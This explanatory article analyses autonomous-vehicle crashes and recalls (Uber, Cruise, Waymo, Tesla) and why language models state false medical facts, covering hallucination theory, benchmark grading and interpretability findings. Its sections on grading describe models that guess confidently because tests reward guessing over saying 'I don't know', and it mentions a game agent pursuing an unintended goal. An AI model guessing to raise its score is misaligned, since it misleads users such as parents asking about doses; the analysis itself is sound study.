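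The car's sensors worked, first detecting her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres.

The software repeatedly misidentified the woman, labelling her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the history of her movements. Without that history she appeared to be standing still, so the software also failed to predict her path. *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, reports that she was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software planned to swerve around what it took for a stationary obstacle. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians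 crossing away from a crosswalk, so it might have predicted her path wrongly even if it had labelled her correctly.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and to rely on the human operator instead. Because false alarms were common, they had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency response so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

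At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from the woman. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared, which the braking rule prevented, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 11. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that the rule against braking in unavoidable crashes had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

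The car's software registered an object for 5.6 seconds but never identified it as a person walking into the car's path, so it would be misleading to say that the car knew about the woman. The knowledge test therefore points to an error. The competence test does too, because the software kept changing the object's label and dropping plans, and showed no skill at bringing about any particular outcome.

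The braking rule was a different sort of fault, because people had written it to work the same way in every similar emergency. They wanted to avoid needless hard braking and relied too much on a bored human. The software carried out their design, and nothing about it suggests an aim of its own.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. Uber was assessing its own software, on a crash it had already studied in detail. But if the claim is right, making the software more capable removed the fault, as one would expect with an unintended error.

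### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems the following month. In its recall notice, the company traced the fault to the software that detects a collision and selects a response. After many kinds of collision, a Cruise car would pull out of traffic so that nobody else ran into it, and after others it would stay where it was. The software wrongly classed this impact as a side collision, so it selected the wrong response.

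The fault therefore began in recognition, and the planning software then followed its rules. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the data for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while the car was pulling over but did not classify or track them.

The camera footage shows only that information about the person under the car reached a sensor, which doesn't establish that the car knew someone was there. The brief detection is stronger evidence, since Shah, Irpan and colleagues would count even a faint internal trace as knowledge. But the detection seems to have had no effect on the decision to keep moving, so under any narrower definition of knowledge, the software didn't know a person was there.

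The competence test could easily mislead here, because the car carried out a coherent manoeuvre after it had already stopped, which looks far more deliberate than a failure to brake. The important question is what the car would have done if it had classified the collision correctly. Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in the same collision. The design already included the intended priority, but the car applied it to a situation it had misclassified.

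### Waymo's flooded road

In San Antonio, the fault came after the car detected the water. The Waymo car slowed, so the detection must have reached the software that sets the speed. It is less clear whether that software could also order a stop. In the recall notice held by NHTSA, Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop, and only on faster roads. A company spokesperson also called the problem "specific to higher-speed roadways", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

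This limit suggests a planning fault. If the software couldn't recognise deep water, the speed limit should matter less, although a faster car has less time to detect it. It makes sense for a planner to treat fast roads differently, because a car that stops suddenly in a 40 mph lane may be hit from behind. With the invented penalties above, a 30% chance of impassable water isn't enough to justify the risk of stopping. Waymo has not confirmed that its planner works this way, and a poor estimate of the water's depth could have contributed.

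The software had evidence only of water that *might* be impassable, and it may have had no representation of a current strong enough to carry a car into a creek, so it is only loosely true that the car "knew" the road was flooded. A human driver who edges into a flooded dip has usually made a similar misjudgement. People would call that driver reckless or unlucky, but they wouldn't assume he intended to be swept away.

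The knowledge test can't rule out a wrong goal here, so the competence test matters more. An engineer could test the software in simulation with the same water on a 25 mph street and on a 45 mph road. If it stopped on the street but drove into the water on the faster road, that would show it could stop for water, and the fault would probably lie in the penalties the designers specified. Crossing the water would still be incidental to driving along the road, and the car showed no skill once it was in the water.

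Waymo enforced its flood restrictions through weather controls and map changes, so it had to forecast where the water would be. In May, after applying those restrictions, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

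Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because the company gave two explanations. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, bringing the total to 13. Waymo took its cars off the freeways and in June recalled 3,871 driving systems.

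For the Phoenix incidents, Waymo reported that the cars had not recognised the signs. For the Bay Area, it blamed software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the fault could have been in planning, recognition or both. In the earlier inequality, p is now the probability that the lane is closed, C the penalty for entering a closed lane, and H the penalty for staying near the other hazard. The car enters when p × C is less than H, which can happen because p is too low, C is too low, or both.

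The June update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change is useful because the software doesn't have to be certain. Waymo also added better information on planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

A self-driving car's errors can easily look deliberate. Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his taxi sped up through a construction zone despite signs, lights and police in the distance, and that police then chased it. A headline in the online magazine Futurism described the car as "fleeing" police. To flee, the software would have needed to represent the police as pursuers and favour escaping from them, and nothing in the recall notice suggests that it did. The June update improved the response to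 emergency vehicles inside construction zones, so Waymo evidently found something wrong there. The software might simply have treated flashing lights as another hazard to leave behind.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a wrong goal. The cars drove smoothly and at speed through places where they should not have been, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. If they did so because they gave the closures too little weight, they also had a stable tendency that their developers never intended. An engineer could test this by replaying the incidents in simulation with the other hazards removed. A car that still drove between the cones would have a recognition fault, while one that stayed in the open lanes would have recognised the closure in the original incident but given it too little weight. Even then, the car would have entered the closed lane while avoiding other hazards, which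 its developers want it to do. They would have misjudged how much avoiding those hazards should count against the cones.

Freeway rides resumed after the update. Waymo told NHTSA that this happened on 25 June, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says July. The incursions resumed in the autumn, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo later counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how, the next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front to hold it back.

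On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). No collisions or injuries were reported from the closed-lane incidents.

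On 19 November, the company filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system; the June recall had covered only the fifth. The new filing again describes failures in both recognition and avoidance. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins credits the words to the California regulator, but his link leads to the recall notice. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy and had not resumed freeway rides. California will lift its restriction only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

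That the incidents returned doesn't prove the cars had a goal that survived the repair. The June update may have covered too few kinds of closure, or it may have corrected p and left C too low. Waymo had also enlarged its California service area in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September. NHTSA is looking into a similar question about Waymo's school-bus recall, since most of those violations happened after the supposed fix.

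Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day for intersections where a person directs traffic. One of its cars was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the instruction still held. Waymo has not explained how its software handled the blocked view, but the most likely cause is a tracking failure, which also occurred in the Uber car in Tempe. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault by 6 November.

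### Rare situations and distribution shift

In all four cases, the developers had poorly prepared the software for the situation it encountered: a woman wheeling a bicycle across a road at night, a woman lying under a car that had just stopped, water covering a high-speed road, and cones closing a lane that had been open an hour earlier.

Such situations are difficult for machine learning because training rewards good performance on average. If a network is trained on a million ordinary lanes and ten coned-off ones, getting the ten wrong barely lowers its average score. Engineers can train it on the rare cases more often, but they first have to think of those cases and then collect or simulate them.

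Distribution shift is a related problem. It occurs when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training and testing, either in what they look like or in how often they come up. A car's overall failure rate is the sum, over every kind of situation, of

how often the situation occurs × how often the car fails in it

Suppose a self-driving car encounters a lane closure once every 100,000 miles in testing and fails at one closure in ten. Closures then cause one failure per million miles. If the company moves the car to freeways with a closure every 1,000 miles, closures will cause a failure every 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often, even though the software is the same. If the new closures also use cones or signs that were rare in the network's training data, the car will fail at more than one closure in ten, which will raise the number of failures per mile further.

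A large fleet encounters rare situations often. If a situation arises once every 600,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will encounter it about once in 50 years. Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars would encounter it slightly more than once a day if each car drove 150 miles a day. Cruise estimated that, without its update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate of driving, Waymo's fleet would cover 10 million miles in about two weeks and 100 million in about five months.

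Companies can also use rarity as an excuse for errors. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall* objects that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and that a service that can't reliably detect cones and closure signs wasn't ready for them. That seems right about construction zones in general. The particular arrangement of cones, signs and nearby traffic that makes the software fail may be rare, but a company can hardly claim that it didn't expect roadworks.

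The crossing in Tempe was also fairly ordinary. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along that stretch of road, though a nearby event probably inflated the number. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs prohibiting crossing. The engineers had designed the system to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks, and no amount of extra training data would have removed that assumption. An engineer's list of possible road events is also a sample, and it can differ from real roads as badly as any training set.

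More training data fixes only some of these errors. Thousands of pictures of cones will help a network that fails to recognise them, but they won't correct a penalty that is too low or supply a missing rule for what to do when a person is under the car.

Distribution shift can expose wrong goals as well as errors. The CoinRun agent seemed faultless until researchers introduced a shift by moving the coin. An accident in unfamiliar conditions therefore doesn't prove that the system merely made a mistake. An error is by far the better explanation for the Tempe crash, given the changing labels and abandoned plans. Waymo's cars drove steadily through the cones, and that behavior alone can't show whether the cause was an error or a wrong goal. To find out, the company would have to compare what its software registered about each closure with how much weight the planner gave it.

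## How language models come to state false medical facts

Like an end-to-end driving network, a chatbot has no separate stages for an investigator to inspect, because one network generates the whole answer, a fragment of text at a time. The best explanations so far for false statements come from the mathematics of training, the way developers grade their models, and a few experiments on a model's internal activity.

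### How a model writes a dose

Engineers call the fragments tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

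Suppose a parent asks how much of a drug to give a child who weighs 12 kg, and the model has so far written "The recommended dose is". A number almost always follows those words in ordinary text, so the model assigns almost all of the probability to numbers. For a common drug, which thousands of documents describe, it might give the right number 98%. For a rare one, it might give 30% to 120 mg, 25% to 60 mg (the right dose), 25% to 90 mg and 20% to 45 mg. A random draw from these probabilities produces a wrong dose three times in four. The parent sees only the number drawn, in a sentence as fluent as the one about the common drug.

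Developers can also set the software to always pick the most likely token. The answer for the rare drug is then 120 mg, twice the right dose, on every attempt. The same gap in the model's knowledge can therefore look like variance or bias, depending on a setting outside the model.

Training produces this spread of probabilities because it pays. At each position in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, four doses are equally likely. If it gives each of them 25%, its penalty is ln 4, or 1.39. If it puts 97% on one dose and 1% on each of the others, it will be right a quarter of the time, and its average penalty will be

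0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 4.61 = 3.46

When a language model hasn't learned a drug's dose, spreading probability across several plausible doses gives a much lower training loss on average than putting nearly all of it on one. "I don't know" gets hardly any probability, because medicine leaflets don't contain those words where the dose should be.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes errors that would arise in any model that developers fit closely to the distribution of text, whatever order it writes in. The paper rejects word-by-word writing as the main explanation, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Writing this way does constrain a model, which has little choice but to name a number once it has written "The recommended dose is".

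### Why perfect training data would not prevent errors

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They began with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a text. They asked whether the resulting "base model" would still produce falsehoods if its training text contained none.

A base model's job is to match the whole range of text that people write. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that does this well must make certain errors. A model can avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only reciting error-free documents from memory, but it would then do that job badly.

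Their proof turns writing into judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The model's rate of false output then has a floor:

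err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of statements that the model mislabels in the "is it valid" test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text those statements make up.

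An invented example shows the formula at work. A drug has 100 plausible doses, from 5 mg to 500 mg in steps of 5, and only one is right. A model with no information gives each dose 1%. The threshold is 1/99, slightly more than 1%, so the model labels every dose as invalid. It is right about all the false doses and wrong about the true one, and since true statements make up half of the test, err_iiv is 1/2. No dose passes the threshold, so δ is 0, and

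err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/99 − 0 = 98.99%

The model's actual error rate is 99%, almost exactly at the floor. When text follows a pattern the model has learned, as in spelling, judging it is easy and the floor drops to zero. This fits users' experience that chatbots rarely misspell a drug's name, even when they get the dose wrong.

A model could fall below the floor if δ were large, but pretraining tends to keep δ small. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. If a model gave too little probability overall to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower its training penalty, so training will usually have made that correction already. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining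 and less so after later training.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are the researchers' standard example of a fact with no pattern behind it. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead researcher, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, none of them in the right season.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The mathematician Alan Turing devised the underlying method, which uses things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If the training text mentions children's doses 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern a combination of drug and age that appears nowhere else, then deleting one mention at random has a one in five chance of removing that dose from the text entirely. A parent's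 next question resembles the deleted mention, so about one question in five should concern a dose the model never saw. Since a well-calibrated base model has to guess at unseen doses, it should get at least about 20% of such questions wrong.

The full theorem is more cautious. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With sr at 20%, 99 wrong doses for each question and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 6.2%. A hundred million guarantee 16.5%. The rule of thumb therefore holds only for very large collections of facts.

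Children's doses also fit the theorem less well than birthdays do. You can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, but a child's dose depends partly on weight, age and the adult dose, and a model can learn those relations. Its guesses should therefore be better than chance, but the wrong ones are also more convincing, because a figure scaled down from the adult dose looks sensible even for a drug that small children break down more slowly than adults.

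Rarity doesn't explain every false statement. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, yet web pages, CVs and other articles usually mention a scientific article many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) suggests that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A poor fit between model and task also explains well-known errors in counting letters. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one.

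Real training text also contains falsehoods, which base models can repeat. The theory assumes clean data, so real error rates should be higher than the floor. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala, defines truth only by what the source documents contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a correct dose, but not if it repeats a wrong dose printed there.

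Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A program that used a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though few people would find it useful.

### How grading rewards a guess

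After pretraining, developers train the base model further to make it helpful and accurate. This post-training removes many falsehoods, including common misconceptions the model learned from its pretraining text. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident guesses persist because of how the field grades models.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a chatbot is 60% confident in a dose. If it gives the dose, its expected score is 0.6, and if it abstains, its score is 0. It should therefore guess, and the same is true at 5% confidence. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score for guessing becomes

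0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and "I don't know" wins. The break-even point is 75% confidence, where the expected gain of 0.75 exactly matches the expected loss of 0.25 × 3. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above confidence t. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, evidently a slip.)

When a test scores wrong answers the same as blank ones, a model that guesses can rank above one that abstains. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, on average getting 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the first would still score 60, but the second would score −20.

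Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and the instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented details. Giving no credit for "I don't know" can favor a model that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

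For the Nature version, the researchers tested whether this kind of grading would discourage a developer from fixing the problem. They added a simple check to four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues report with and without a one-point penalty.

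| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by two-thirds but also lowered its accuracy by ten points, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and the check improved every model's score at every penalty. All four models were still badly overconfident. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 or 9 points, so it would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

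The experiment shows that accuracy rankings penalise a useful fix, but not that they caused the models to guess. Testing that would require comparing similar models trained under different grading. The explanation also suits OpenAI, because it shifts some of the blame from the company's models to tests that the whole industry uses. The arithmetic is still sound, and it applies equally to a model that searches the web, since a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a model that guesses because guessing raises its score is making an error or pursuing a wrong goal.

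Stating the penalty for a wrong answer works in a test, but a parent who asks about a fever medicine won't state one, so the chatbot has to infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated rules have the advantage of resembling how people really use chatbots.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so some process inside them must separate questions they can answer from questions they can't. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable replica of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the replica to map how the features influence one another, then checked the map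 by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

The researchers first tested the model with a name it didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When the model simply continued a sentence about which sport he plays, as a base model would, it wrote "pickleball". When they asked it the same thing as a chatbot, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features caused the apology. These features seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the chatbot something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

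By contrast, the name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball". The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. Instead of apologising, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

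This suggested how a hallucination might arise without tampering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model had declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study describing these experiments.

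The same kind of error could occur with drugs, though Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this. The name of a common painkiller would be as familiar to a model as Karpathy's. If that familiarity suppresses "can't answer", the model may give a dose for a premature baby even though it has learned only the adult dose. An obscure drug might be safer in this respect, because its name would leave the default refusal in place. The worst errors would then come from rare questions about well-known drugs, which would partly reverse the pattern expected from the statistics of rare facts.

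The Karpathy answer looks like an error under the knowledge test. The internal evidence shows that a signal for a familiar name acted as a signal that the answer was available, but it doesn't show that the model represented the correct answer and gave a different one.

The same researchers did examine how a model answers one kind of medical question. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. As it produced this answer, features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active, although the question never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A medical answer can therefore depend on a diagnosis that appears nowhere in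 the conversation, and if that diagnosis were wrong, the advice would read just as well.

These examples are selected successes of a method that is still at an early stage. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they tried. They often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer, and switching on the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

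### What medical tests have measured

Measured rates of false medical answers range from under 2% to over 60%, largely because researchers ask different questions and count different things.

In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues published an audit of five consumer chatbots in BMJ Open. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), they asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts rated the 250 answers and judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% in total.

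*Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports that the chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions and that none reliably produced accurate references. Both results fit the earlier explanations, since a model that guesses whenever guessing is rewarded will rarely decline, and references are a known weakness. But the article's headline overstates the main finding, because "problematic" is a broader category than "wrong". BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes incomplete answers as well as false ones.

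The 49.6% is also a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, and Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* adds that they designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misleading advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) nevertheless calls the audit a real-world test, with open-ended questions and closed ones that call for a short reply. Both descriptions may be fair, because real people ask loaded questions about vaccines and miracle diets. But the audit doesn't measure how common such questions are among all the health questions people ask.

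*Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the chatbots performed about equally well overall, although Grok gave the largest share of highly problematic answers. With 50 answers for each chatbot, small differences could easily be due to chance. The age of the models matters more, because Tiller and colleagues collected the answers in February 2025 and all five companies had newer models by the time the results appeared.

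*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* examined advice on treating strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. Six language models working alone had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an average omission rate of 38.5%. When several copies of a model divided the work, the rates fell to 20.6% and 24.5%. In both arrangements, the models left out something important more often than they made something up.

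Published hallucination rates for summaries of medical text range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. A range can be this wide partly because studies may count either sentences or whole summaries. If 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination, and each sentence's chance is independent of the others, a 20-sentence summary has a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.985²⁰). The same model could therefore have a reported rate of 1.5% or 26%. The checklist also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, of which only two tested their models on data from other institutions and only one analysed the risk to patients.

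In 2024, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared a language model's notes with physicians' notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On a five-point scale, the model's notes scored 4.52 for correctness and the physicians' scored 4.90. The gap in completeness was smaller, 4.00 against 4.16, because physicians leave things out too. None of the notes received the lowest mark for correctness or completeness.

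More recent hallucination figures come from tests of general knowledge. The late-2025 models in the SimpleQA experiment gave wrong answers to between 28% and 47% of questions without the check. Live in the Future, a website, reports second-hand results for three 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36%. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all questions right, so it was wrong on about 37% of the total (0.86 × 43%). Test designers pick obscure facts, so neither set of figures measures how often these models would make errors about common drugs. The figures do suggest that models from different companies differ a great deal in how readily they abstain.

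### Invention, old knowledge, omission and misreading

A single hallucination rate can combine errors with different causes. An invented dose fits the theory of rare facts, in which a model that lacks the figure produces a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues also distinguish falsehoods that contradict the outside world from those that contradict the user's own words. A chatbot that summarises a patient's notes and adds an allergy that the notes rule out has made the second kind of error, even though it was given the correct information.

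A model can also state a false medical fact because its knowledge is outdated rather than missing. Suppose 900 documents in the training text give an old dose and 100 give the new one that replaced it. A well-calibrated base model will give the old dose 90% of the time. The old dose is one of the best-supported facts the model has, so its familiarity wouldn't trigger "can't answer", and asking the question again would mostly produce the same reply. Under the framework that *Innovation* describes, the old dose wouldn't count as a hallucination, since it appears in the documents. The choice of sources can increase the imbalance. Tiller and colleagues note that chatbots draw on forums and social media, and that the scientific part of their data is usually limited to freely available articles, which BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026)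 puts at 30–50% of published studies.

An answer can leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true. A chatbot might give the right dose of a fever medicine but fail to mention that the child's cough syrup contains the same drug. A test that checks each statement separately would rate this answer as fully correct. Efforts to reduce invented facts can make omissions worse, because a model that drops every uncertain detail will sometimes drop a warning.

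The user can also misread a correct answer, or apply it to a situation they never described to the chatbot. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, but neither the question nor the answer shows the misunderstanding.

### The man who replaced his table salt

In August 2025, three doctors at the University of Washington published a case report about a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with bromide. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet, so for three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes how he then arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, believing that his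 neighbour was poisoning him. His recovery took three weeks, according to The Mining Journal's *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025).

The case report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, states that he made the switch "after consultation with ChatGPT". That phrase gives the order of events but not what ChatGPT told him. The doctors could not verify the exchange, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a much less dramatic report.

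All four kinds of failure fit the known facts. ChatGPT may have invented a recommendation to eat sodium bromide. It may have drawn on very old medical texts, since doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative. It may have correctly said that bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, without warning that people shouldn't eat it. Or it may have given that warning and the man missed it. In the Mining Journal's account, ChatGPT told him that bromide could be swapped for chloride, which fits the last three explanations equally well.

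The doctors also asked ChatGPT a similar question. Their test can show what ChatGPT is capable of answering, but not what it told the man, because its replies vary between attempts and depend on the exact wording, the user's earlier messages and the model version. The Mining Journal names version 3.5, but that is hard to confirm without the man's chat log.

When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, the company pointed to its terms of service, which say that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The terms are relevant to who is responsible, but they don't explain what went wrong. To find out, an investigator would need the full conversation and access to the same version of the model. The investigator could then send it the man's messages a few hundred times and count how often it recommended bromide as food, how often it mentioned cleaning, and how often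 it gave a warning that a worried reader could overlook.

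## Errors that training or design rewards

Some harmful behaviour is hard to classify as an error or a wrong goal because the system's makers built it in or training rewarded it. People can agree on the facts of such a case and still disagree about how to classify it. A simple example is a car that rolled through stop signs because its makers had programmed it to.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to customers who were trying out Full Self-Driving Beta, its driver-assistance system. The update included a "rolling stop" feature, which let a car travel at up to 5.6 mph through a junction with stop signs on every road without stopping. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over the feature in January 2022.

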